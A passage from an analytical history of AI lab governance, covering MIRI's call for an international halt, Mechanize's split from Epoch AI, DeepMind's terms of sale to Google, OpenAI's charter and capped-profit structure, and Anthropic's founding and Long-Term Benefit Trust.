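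Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios for *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that MIRI's secrecy policy would be useful if only because it would show others the consequences. The policy turned out to be a poor test of secrecy. Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the private project had "largely failed," and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. If the project produced little, there was probably little for secrecy to protect, while the drawbacks were real either way. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a critic still asked why a rational donor should choose MIRI over other groups.

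Part of the failure may have come from working without a concrete design, as Legg had warned. MIRI was looking for new foundations while the rest of the field built on gradient descent. Soares favored this approach because he believed that systems like those of 2018 would be too opaque to align, even after major progress on making them robust. Even if he was right, the problem he chose may have been too hard for a small group to solve in the time available.

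### Asking everyone else to stop

Until 2023, MIRI's policy of waiting had applied mostly to itself. That year it began asking governments to make everyone wait. In January 2024 Bourgon, its new chief executive, explained that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and that after ChatGPT the public and politicians had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. MIRI now wanted an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. If governments wouldn't go that far, it wanted them to build an "off switch," the legal and technical means to shut down dangerous projects later.

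Bourgon admitted that such efforts "seem very unlikely to save us," but he thought every other plan was less likely to work. One staff member added a dissenting note, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength and that persuading decision-makers at the labs would probably achieve more over the next one to three years than hoping for substantial regulation. A reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would put people off technical work.

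MIRI doesn't want the halt to last forever. Bourgon wrote that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares would first make people more intelligent and then let them work on alignment. Yudkowsky was already interested in this idea in 2002, as a separate line of research.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains a draft of the kind of treaty MIRI has in mind. The treaty would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using current, safe AI. MIRI has also tried to answer the objection that China would never agree, in a memo updated in October 2026 that collects statements by the Chinese government and prominent figures in favor of international cooperation.

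The campaign has attracted more money than the private research did. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the 2025 appeal raised $3.4 million of a $6 million target, which was still the most successful in its history. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, then gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, which roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. *Announcing* (2026) also reports that in 2026 MIRI's staff published six papers on AI governance and started a news channel, AI StopWatch. MIRI now holds that the world should stop all AI development until someone has solved alignment. It also concedes that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency."

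### Epoch AI and Mechanize

Epoch AI started in 2022 with much of its early funding from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker concerned about AI risk. But its forecasts and benchmarks are also useful to people building AI. Around the turn of 2025, it became known that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics test, and could see most of the problems. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder, acknowledged that Epoch should have been more open about this.

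In April 2025 Besiroglu left with two colleagues, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, to start Mechanize, which builds simulated workplaces as training environments. In the launch announcement, the founders said their goal was to fully automate the economy, which they expected to bring vast abundance. They also noted that the potential market was enormous, since the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year.

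The founders disagreed with MIRI about how fast AI would advance as well as about its benefits. In an interview released with the launch, Erdil and Besiroglu told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, one of their investors, that AGI might be about 30 years away. People who expect slow progress have less reason to fear a sudden loss of control and more reason to object to delay.

In a later essay, *The future of AI is already written*, Mechanize argued that full automation is coming whatever any one group decides, so people can only choose whether to hurry it along. This is a stronger form of the argument that others will build it anyway. But even if full automation is inevitable, that doesn't settle the dispute, because anyone who brings it about sooner leaves less time for safety research.

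TechCrunch reported some of the objections at the launch. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, saw the new company as nearly confirming that Epoch's research had been feeding into frontier capabilities work. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, thought that automating most labor would be a huge loss for most people. Besiroglu answered that people also receive income from rents, dividends and government welfare, though people who own little would be relying on the government.

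An Epoch director joked on X about getting a communications crisis as a birthday present. Epoch stayed a nonprofit and kept publishing measurements, including the estimates of the labs' spending described earlier. Mechanize began with software engineering. In September 2025 TechCrunch reported that Mechanize was offering engineers $500,000 salaries to build training environments and, according to two unnamed sources, was already working with Anthropic.

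### What each choice cost

The institute probably lost little AI progress when Yudkowsky decided to stop. His plan had called for one or two full-time developers at first, and nothing suggests that they could have built a seed AI by 2010. The greater loss was that MIRI later had no advanced system of its own to test its ideas on and no say in how the labs ran theirs.

MIRI influenced people who went on to build AI. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that it introduced DeepMind's founders to their first major funder, one of several effects they now regard "with ambivalence or regret." They also quote Sam Altman as saying that Yudkowsky "was critical in the decision to start OpenAI." Altman may have been teasing an opponent, and DeepMind might well have found funding elsewhere. Even so, MIRI seems to have made AGI more interesting to people who chose to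 build it, despite its own decision not to.

Epoch lost three researchers and some trust among people who had seen its work as contributing to safety. Mechanize's effect on the pace of AI, like a new lab's, depends on whether others would soon have done the same work. But a company that supplies training environments could speed up several labs at once without training a frontier model itself.

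## Limits written in at the start: DeepMind's sale to Google and OpenAI's charter

DeepMind's founders set out to build AGI and worried about who would control it. When they sold the company to Google in 2014, they tried to settle part of that question in the terms of sale. OpenAI's founders, who distrusted Google, tried to settle it a year later with a nonprofit, and afterward with a charter. Both groups wrote their limits early, when accepting them meant giving up very little.

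### What Google promised DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it for a reported $400 million to $650 million, after DeepMind's talks with Facebook ended. The founders asked for an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology and a ban on military and intelligence uses. They also wanted some independence and a headquarters in London, according to *Book Review*, an article on Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*.

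Neither DeepMind nor Google published the full terms, so it is hard to know how binding they were. DeepMind's founders could perhaps have sued Google over a broken promise, but Google employed them and paid for their computers. They could also have resigned. Nobody outside the two companies could enforce the terms.

The ethics board seems to have done very little. Google and DeepMind declined for years to reveal who sat on it. Its best-known meeting took place in 2015 at SpaceX, whose owner, Elon Musk, was a member. In Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, a former aide recalls that Musk left convinced that Google did not intend to limit its own power. Musk helped to found a rival that same year, so he was not a neutral judge. But the board apparently never met again, and nothing public suggests that it had the power to stop a project.

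DeepMind's leaders then spent years asking for a separate legal structure. The options included a partial spinout and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups (Singh, 2021, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, summarizing a Wall Street Journal report by Parmy Olson). The founders argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google answered that independence made no sense after it had invested so much in DeepMind.

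Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in late April 2021. The founders had wanted a board to oversee Google, but an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would instead review DeepMind's work.

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group. *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging* records that Hassabis took charge of the new Google DeepMind and Jeff Dean of Google Brain became its chief scientist. Hassabis told staff he believed the merger would get them to their goals faster. He had lost the argument over independence but gained control of far more people and computers, and a founder who cared about safety might reasonably have thought this a fair exchange. But it left him dependent on Google's goodwill, which the 2014 terms were meant to avoid.

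Only one of those terms, the London headquarters, clearly survives in 2026. The independent ethics board is gone, and the lab now makes Gemini, the model behind Google's main AI products. The military ban has lapsed in practice. Google removed a promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance from its public principles in February 2025, and that December the US Defense Department began offering Gemini to its staff. It is not publicly known whether Google ever formally released itself from its promises to DeepMind.

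### A counterweight to Google

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not," and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a LessWrong compilation of court exhibits and emails that OpenAI published. The lawyers and the company each chose what to release, so the collection has gaps, but it is the fullest record of what the founders told one another at the time.

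Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, proposed that a foundation own the technology. He, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz would decide how to use it when the right course wasn't obvious. Researchers would receive shares in Y Combinator's start-ups, so their wealth wouldn't depend on what they built. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

That November, Altman suggested a stricter rule. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. The board could then have refused a release and would have had some means of holding staff to its decision. But the rule would not have covered training or internal use, and it relied on OpenAI's executives to recognize the danger and bring it to the board. Musk replied only about the corporate structure,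 saying that an ordinary company "with a parallel nonprofit" would probably be better. The emails don't show whether the rule ever took effect.

OpenAI announced itself on December 11, 2015, as a nonprofit that didn't need to make money for investors. The founders wanted AI distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely," according to the press release reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015). Musk had pressed for a public commitment of $1 billion because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and he promised to cover whatever others didn't give. The nonprofit raised far less. It received under $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, according to OpenAI (Fortune, 2024).

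The founders soon qualified their openness in private. In January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court papers warned Musk that publishing AI research openly could increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, partly agreed. He wrote that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware. He expected OpenAI to share less as it got closer to building AI, but wrote that sharing everything helped with recruitment for the time being. Musk replied, "Yup." OpenAI's later secrecy was therefore less of a reversal than people who took its name literally thought.

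### The contest over control

By mid-2017 the founders had begun to doubt that a nonprofit could pay for the work. Sutskever wrote in June that the smallest computing cluster a competitive lab needed had become 10 to 100 times larger. In July he asked to expand from 600 to 5,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models. He estimated that over the next year the equipment would cost up to $12 million and running it would cost $5–6 million, and he expected the hardware budget to grow exponentially after that. The next day Greg Brockman reported Musk's view that a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure, and said that he and Sutskever agreed.

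Then they had to decide who would control the new company. According to Brockman, Musk wanted 50–60% of the equity. In September Musk wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control," but that this would change quickly. He pictured a board of perhaps 16 people on which he would have about a quarter of the influence.

Sutskever and Brockman replied on September 20 in an email headed "Honest Thoughts." They wrote that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI," and they doubted that he would give it up later. Musk had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because the company would matter much more than any individual in it once it was on track to AGI. This is a serious weakness of resignation as a check on a lab's leader, because resigning is least effective when the stakes are highest.

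They also told Altman they didn't understand why he wanted the title of chief executive so much, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They admitted that the prospect of a financial return had kept them from pressing the question of control. Nine minutes later, Musk called off the talks and said he would give no more money until they committed to stay. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

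All four men in this exchange wanted to build AGI, and none argued for waiting. They treated safety mostly as a question of who would own AGI. OpenAI stayed a nonprofit for the time being because its founders couldn't agree on who should run the company that would replace it.

OpenAI kept looking for money, and in January 2018 it considered an initial coin offering, the sale of a new digital currency to the public. Altman told Musk that members of the safety team had many concerns about it and that he wanted to consult the whole staff. Musk refused to support the offering, which he thought would destroy OpenAI's credibility, and by March OpenAI had dropped it. The safety team's concerns may have contributed to that decision, but Musk had more power to stop the plan.

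At the end of that month Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google." Andrej Karpathy, who led AI work at Musk's car company, Tesla, suggested that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow." Musk forwarded the suggestion to Sutskever and Brockman with his approval, but they didn't take it up. Musk left the board in February. OpenAI said at the time that Tesla's growing interest in AI gave him a conflict of interest, according to *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019). In 2024 the company said that Musk had tried and failed to make OpenAI part of Tesla. Both explanations could be true, and the emails support the later one.

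Musk's influence over OpenAI had come mainly from his funding, and he gave up that influence when he left. Altman filled the gap, and disputes among the remaining executives later contributed to the founding of Anthropic. When Musk tried to hold OpenAI to its original purpose, he had to sue as an outsider, and the case reached trial in 2026.

### The promise to stop competing

Brockman had answered Musk's warning of certain failure with a plan to keep what he called "the moral high ground." He wrote that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit, put more effort into safety, and make clear that it was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race."

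A version of that last idea went into the charter that OpenAI published in April 2018. According to To Vima, Dario Amodei contributed more to the document than Brockman did. In the charter, OpenAI wrote that it feared a race that left no time for adequate safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." Altman sent Musk a draft a week before publication, and Musk replied, "Sounds fine."

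No other frontier lab is known to have made a similar promise. If OpenAI had kept it, two careful projects wouldn't have had to race each other to the end. But OpenAI would have had to decide for itself whether a rival was ahead, had good values and was taking adequate precautions. A company is badly placed to judge this when the answer could end its own business. The words "typical" and "might" also left OpenAI room to keep competing even if all the conditions held.

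The promise also left out the most dangerous case, a careless rival in the lead. Such a rival would not qualify for help, so OpenAI would be free to keep racing against it, and in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, close races like this lead teams to take fewer precautions. OpenAI did not explain what it would do if two rivals qualified. Both could have a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years, since one's success would not rule out the other's.

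The nonprofit's directors could have ordered OpenAI's executives to carry out the promise. The rival could not enforce it, because it had no contract with OpenAI. State attorneys general, who supervise charities, might have argued that OpenAI was neglecting its purpose, but a breach would have been hard to prove because the promise left so much to OpenAI's judgment.

In February 2023, OpenAI cited its charter's promise to assist another project rather than race it as part of the structure that gave the company good incentives. Nobody is known to have invoked the promise. The closest case came that November, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then approached Anthropic about a merger. Amodei declined, and there is no public sign that the directors were acting under the charter.

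By 2026 the company's position had changed. In April, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles for OpenAI's work but didn't include the promise to assist a rival. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. It is less clear whether OpenAI had formally withdrawn the promise, because the charter was still on its website in June. Altman had written that OpenAI would be open about how and why its principles changed, but he didn't explain why the promise was left out.

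In place of the old promise, the new document says Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before proceeding. This is broader than the old promise in one respect, since it could apply even when OpenAI is in the lead. But it is only an expectation, and the document doesn't specify what would trigger such a period or who would decide that one had begun.

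Altman's reasoning about power had changed as well. On his blog that month he compared AGI to the "ring of power," which makes people do crazy things, and argued for sharing the technology widely so that nobody held the ring. On that view, combining two leading projects looks more like a danger than a safeguard. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote that commercial competition "drives progress" and helps prevent a concentration of power. This argument has some merit, but it doesn't address the worry that competition would leave too little time for safety.

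### A company with capped profits

OpenAI was already planning to take investors' money when it wrote the charter. On March 25, 2018, Shivon Zilis, who advised both Musk and OpenAI, told Musk that Altman was working on a way for four or five large companies to invest, with returns capped at 50 times their investment. This may explain why the charter contains no promise to remain a nonprofit, although Brockman had recommended two months earlier that OpenAI try to remain one. In the charter, OpenAI promises only to minimize conflicts of interest while gathering "substantial resources."

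In March 2019 OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a capped-profit company. OpenAI (2019) said it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and that no existing legal structure struck the right balance between raising money and serving its mission. In the draft that Altman had sent Musk a few days earlier, OpenAI said more bluntly that it had considered becoming an ordinary for-profit but was "afraid that doing so would mean giving up our mission."

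OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. For someone who put in $10 million, TechCrunch noted, the cap would apply only after $1 billion in returns. OpenAI argued that AGI would be worth so much more than the capped returns that most of the value would still go to the nonprofit. If OpenAI succeeded only as an ordinary technology company, though, nearly all the profits might go to investors.

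OpenAI and its investors agreed to several other limits:

| Term | Who could enforce it, and against whom | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The company's duty to the charter comes before profit | The nonprofit's board, against investors and staff | No public case of the board using it to refuse investors a return |
| Only directors without a financial stake vote where profit and mission conflict | The directors, against one another | No public dispute over a vote |
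| Returns stop at the cap and the rest goes to the nonprofit | The nonprofit, against investors | The cap ended in 2025 |
| The board can cancel all equity if safety requires it, as Altman described the structure to Musk in 2022 | The board, against everyone with a stake | No known use |
| Microsoft may sell only technology that falls short of AGI | OpenAI, against Microsoft | The AGI limit ended in April 2026 |

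On paper, these terms gave the nonprofit's board great power over investors. Investors had no right to overrule the board, but OpenAI kept needing more money, and investors could refuse to provide it or, as SoftBank later did, attach conditions. OpenAI had also reserved the right to change the arrangement, writing in 2019 that "we may update our implementation as the world changes."

State officials could act against the nonprofit itself, as Delaware's and California's did when they set conditions for the 2025 restructuring. A year later, *OpenAI Report Card* complained that OpenAI had done the bare minimum to separate the two boards, with only two of 11 directors serving solely on the nonprofit's board. The mission that officials had to protect was also becoming less specific. OpenAI changed its official mission statement six times in nine years and eventually dropped the word "safely" (Gioino,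 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) dates the largest cut to 2024, when OpenAI reduced several sentences to one about AGI benefiting all of humanity.

### Microsoft and the meaning of AGI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. In an earlier deal, in 2016, Microsoft had offered $60 million of computing for $10 million if OpenAI would help promote its products. Musk wrote that the proposal made him "feel nauseous." Microsoft dropped the promotion and agreed that either side could leave at any time. OpenAI no longer had that freedom after the 2019 investment. Microsoft owned what Brockman called a significant but not majority stake in the new company, had a right, not yet used, to a seat on the nonprofit's board, and was to become OpenAI's preferred supplier of computing.

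Brockman told Kahn that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology" and would refuse if a license went against its mission. Ben Recht, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley who had never believed in the mission, called OpenAI a "weird Silicon Valley vanity project." Brockman was probably right about OpenAI's legal rights, but a company that relies on one partner for money and computers will find it hard to refuse that partner.

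OpenAI also limited the deal to technology short of AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows what became of this limit. The charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is too vague for a contract worth billions. According to documents The Information reported on in 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in 2023 that they would consider AGI achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

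That definition is easier to apply, but it measures profit. A system could be dangerously capable long before it earned $100 billion, and Microsoft would still have rights to it. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. On April 27, 2026, they made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and gave Microsoft a license that runs through 2032. Willison took these changes to mean that the clause, which OpenAI had never used, no longer applied.

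### Did the cost of computing undo the limits?

OpenAI says it restructured in 2019 because AI had become too expensive for a nonprofit. Later figures support this. The nonprofit had raised roughly $135 million in all, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research computing in 2024 alone, about 37 times as much. At that rate, even the full $1 billion that the founders announced in 2015 would have lasted less than three months.

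OpenAI changed its structure because of what it expected to spend later. Musk suggested an ordinary company alongside the nonprofit in November 2015, before OpenAI had bought any computers. When the founders agreed in July 2017 that they might have to give up the nonprofit, Sutskever was asking for at most $18 million over the next year, which donors could have paid. In December 2018, three months before OpenAI announced the capped-profit company, Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two years "even with aggressive growth."

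Those expectations depended on OpenAI's choice to compete. In the charter, it wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" and that safety and policy work alone would not be enough. A group that accepts this has to match the richest lab's spending. In January 2018, Karpathy warned that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete but kept publishing its research, "you might in fact be making things worse," because Google could copy the results for free. Karpathy took this as a reason to find more money. It was an equally good reason to publish less or to stop doing capabilities research, though OpenAI's leaders don't seem to have considered stopping.

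Pay was another cost. Sutskever earned more than $1.9 million in 2016, and Brockman reported that when OpenAI lost people, it was almost always over pay. Donors can fund high salaries, but they can't offer shares in a company that might become enormously valuable. OpenAI could offer such shares after 2019.

Dependence on somebody else's computers also weakened DeepMind's case for independence. Sutskever wrote in 2017 that DeepMind had rented 5,000 GPUs from Google Brain for AlphaGo, its Go-playing program. An independent DeepMind would have had to buy that computing from Google or find another backer. Karpathy guessed in early 2018 that DeepMind might be costing about $500 million a year, around 2.5% of Alphabet's $20 billion profit in 2016. Google could easily have afforded a more independent DeepMind if it had wanted one, and DeepMind's costs mainly gave Google a good reason to refuse.

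Computing costs explain the missing safety limits much less well. The ethics board had apparently stopped meeting by the end of 2015, when training runs were still cheap by later standards, and Google could have kept it for almost no money. The promise to assist a rival required nothing of OpenAI until it applied. By then, keeping it might have meant giving up everything OpenAI had built, including the tens of billions of dollars that investors had put in. That gave OpenAI a strong reason to stop making the promise, but the promise already depended on OpenAI's own judgment of its rivals in 2018, when the company had much less to lose.

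## Leaving to found a new lab: Anthropic

Dario Amodei helped write OpenAI's charter, which promised to assist a careful rival. Less than three years after OpenAI published it, he and some colleagues left to found a rival, Anthropic. They had produced GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that made OpenAI well known, and they planned to train larger ones. They disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about how to build powerful AI, not whether to, and at least as much about who should be in charge.

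### From a shared house to a separate company

The fullest account is the Wall Street Journal reconstruction by Hagey and Jin that To Vima republished in 2026. It begins in early 2016 in a group house on Delano Avenue in San Francisco, where Amodei lived with his sister Daniela and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky had criticized the Singularity Institute four years earlier. Greg Brockman, a friend of Daniela's from the payments company Stripe, often visited.

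Brockman once argued that if AI was going to change everyone's life, its makers should tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Amodei and Karnofsky thought it might be unwise to broadcast the boldest predictions. On sensitive subjects, such as how fast AI was advancing, Amodei wanted to tell the government first. Brockman concluded that the two men didn't want the public to know, and years later he came to see this disagreement as the core difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. His reading doesn't quite fit Amodei's later career as one of the most outspoken public figures on AI's effects.

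Amodei joined OpenAI in mid-2016 anyway. The next year, Elon Musk asked Brockman and Ilya Sutskever to list every employee's important contributions, and 10% to 20% of the 60 employees lost their jobs. Amodei thought the firings were needlessly cruel.

That fall, an ethics and policy adviser whom Amodei had hired suggested that OpenAI could coordinate among AI companies, and eventually between them and the US government. Brockman saw a way to raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, which include Russia and China, so as not to upset the world order. Amodei considered this close to treason and thought about quitting, but OpenAI discussed the idea only briefly. This is the sharpest disagreement of principle in the account, and it was about who should have AGI rather than when to build it.

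After Musk left in early 2018, Sam Altman and Amodei agreed that the staff had lost faith in Brockman and Sutskever. Amodei said he would stay if neither of them was in charge, and Altman promised this. Amodei then learned from a remark by Brockman that Altman had also told the pair they could fire him if they thought he was doing a bad job. Amodei felt that the two promises conflicted. People who can fire the boss are in some sense in charge, although Altman could perhaps have kept both promises to the letter.

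The next fight was over language models. Alec Radford had laid the groundwork for the GPT series, and Daniela Amodei, who had joined OpenAI to work on management and recruiting, led the project with him. Brockman wanted to take part. Dario, then research director, wanted to keep him off it entirely, while Altman lobbied on Brockman's behalf. Daniela offered to step down rather than accept Brockman. At a staff meeting, Dario listed his reasons for refusing, and Radford was mortified when Dario included the fact that Radford didn't want to work with Brockman. Altman and Brockman reluctantly gave way.

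In November 2019 the two sides tried a truce. Altman agreed to Dario's request for a promotion to vice president of research, and wrote to the board that Dario would report to him and receive the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Dario had promised not to disparage colleagues' projects he didn't believe in.

The truce lasted a few months. Altman then called the Amodeis into a conference room and accused them of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. They denied it. Altman said he had heard it from another executive, so Daniela brought in that executive, who said she had no idea what he meant. According to the Journal, Altman then denied having said it, and the siblings began shouting at him. Altman has since said that he remembers it differently and that he accused them only of "political behavior."

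By March 2020 relations were so bad that Altman asked his executives to review one another. Brockman accused Daniela of abusing her power by creating bureaucratic processes to get her way. Altman had read the review beforehand and called it "tough but fair". Daniela rebutted it point by point. Hagey and Jin don't describe the processes, so it is unclear whether any were safety checks.

Late that year a group formed around Dario to start a company, and Daniela led the negotiations over their exit. Altman went to Dario's house to ask him to stay. Dario demanded to report directly to the board, which would have removed Altman's control over research. Nobody has reported that the board considered this demand.

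In his last weeks at OpenAI, Dario Amodei wrote a memo describing two kinds of company. A market company, such as OpenAI, expected to improve the world by selling useful products, eventually including AGI. A public-good company would do safety research and address AGI's dangers and opportunities. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market, so even when he was angriest, he still wanted some commercial work. It is unclear whether he meant the percentages to apply to money, staff or attention.

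### Safety, money, trust and credit

OpenAI (2020) announced Amodei's departure on December 29. In a statement quoted in the LessWrong thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, Altman thanked Amodei, wished "him and his co-founders" well and looked forward to "a collaborative relationship." He gave no hint of a quarrel, but departing executives and their employers often prefer to keep quarrels private, so the statement is poor evidence that they parted as friends.

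In a July 2023 interview that was the basis for Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Amodei said a group within OpenAI had held two beliefs more strongly than most people there. They thought models would keep improving, almost without limit, as developers used more computing power. They also thought that scale alone would not give a model good values, so it needed alignment work as well. "We really trusted each other and wanted to work together," he said.

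By 2026 he was blunter. Business Today reports that he told Bloomberg there was no point arguing with people when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them." After OpenAI won a Pentagon deal while Anthropic was fighting a government ban, he called OpenAI "mendacious" in a message to staff and linked this to behavior he had "seen often" from Altman.

As a rival's chief executive, Amodei has a strong incentive to talk like this, but his distrust seems to be older than the rivalry. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes memos that Amodei, Sutskever and others at OpenAI compiled about Altman. The New Yorker's reporters called them "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations." The memos come from people in conflict with Altman, so they are better evidence of what Amodei believed than of what Altman did.

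None of the quarrels in the Journal's account was about delaying or canceling a model. Amodei's terms for staying were about whom he would report to and work with, and he is not known to have asked OpenAI to give up its partnership with Microsoft or its first commercial product, which it had launched that year. The account doesn't fit well with the popular story that safety-minded researchers left because OpenAI wouldn't slow down.

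The safety explanation is stronger when it includes distrust of OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI's limits on itself, including the charter, depended heavily on their judgment and good faith. Someone who had concluded that Altman didn't keep his promises therefore had a safety reason to leave, even without a dispute over a particular model. From outside, that reason would look much like a personal grudge, and Amodei may have had both.

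Dario Amodei thought Altman underplayed his role. He was annoyed that Brockman went on a podcast to discuss the charter, and angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were going to meet former President Barack Obama without him. These grievances probably mattered, but they explain his own departure better than those of the nearly a dozen others who left, most of whom had no such claim to credit. The others may simply have trusted him more than Altman, which is roughly what he said in 2023.

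The commercial explanation is only partly true. Amodei objected to a company whose main purpose was selling things, but he soon needed investors and customers too. Distrust of Altman probably explains more of the departure than any other motive, since it connects the conflicting promises, the conference room scene and the demand to report to the board.

Unlike Yudkowsky, who stopped trying to build AI when he lost confidence in his own plans, the Amodeis and their colleagues still believed in scaling when they lost confidence in the people running OpenAI. They left and founded Anthropic, so two organizations were now training large language models instead of one. By 2022 Anthropic had the first Claude, which it held back from release. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the rivalry brought on the generative AI boom sooner.

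### A public purpose and a board to protect it

Anthropic's founders formed a Delaware public benefit corporation instead of copying OpenAI's nonprofit. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and its directors must also consider the people the company materially affects.

In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain how a public benefit corporation differs from an ordinary one. Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to stockholders by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations.

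This form permits directors to turn down money, but it gives the public no way to make them do so. Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Anthropic therefore added an unusual stockholder, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the founders wrote an earlier version, a "Long-Term Benefit Committee," into the documents for their first investment round in 2021. That is stronger evidence of their concerns than any later interview, because they accepted a limit on their own control within months of leaving OpenAI. But the committee wasn't due to elect its first director until 2023.

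The trust has five seats. After a year-long search, Anthropic's board picked the first trustees, including Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation. Since then, the trustees have elected their successors after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Trustees serve one-year terms and have no financial stake in the company.

The trustees elect and can remove some of the directors through a special class of stock, Class T. They began with one of five seats, and the number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. The board now has seven seats, and the trust fills four. Directors appoint the chief executive and can dismiss him, so the trustees can influence a decision about a model only indirectly, by choosing the directors who oversee the executives making that decision. Anthropic wanted the trustees to make sure,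 for example, that its leaders had reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of putting being first to market above everything else. It never expected them to take part in ordinary business.

The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major actions and can ask for information, though Anthropic may withhold some of it, such as customers' confidential data.

Anthropic's outside lawyers on the project, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, set out three ways to change the arrangement:

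1. The trustees and the stockholders agree to the change.
2. The trustees and the directors agree to it, but only until the trust has the power to elect most of the board.
3. A large enough majority of stockholders approves it, with or without the trustees.

### The case that the trust is weak

Critics focused on the last of these. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites it as a reason to doubt that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Trustees who know that investors can take away their powers may never test them. Outsiders also couldn't tell how large a majority investors would need to do so. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, written in October 2026, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops (2026) was still looking for the answer. The writer found no such provision in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation,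 inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, and asked Anthropic to publish the agreement.

Anthropic had defended the override from the start. It called the trust an experiment and argued that there had to be a way to repair it, because a new institution is unlikely to be right at the first attempt. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power, making the trust harder to undo as the stakes grew. Morley and colleagues added that the override protects stockholders against the trustees.

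This is a fair defense of an untried design, but the override matters only when trustees and investors seriously disagree, and Anthropic created the trust largely for such disagreements.

An empty board seat also weakened the trust. Jay Kreps, one of its directors, resigned in May 2026, and by early October the trustees hadn't replaced him. By loops's count, the trust had chosen three of the six remaining directors. The other three were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and an investors' representative. As chief executive, Dario Amodei breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest, so during those months his side could have won a vote against every director the trust had chosen. There is no sign that the board ever split this way.

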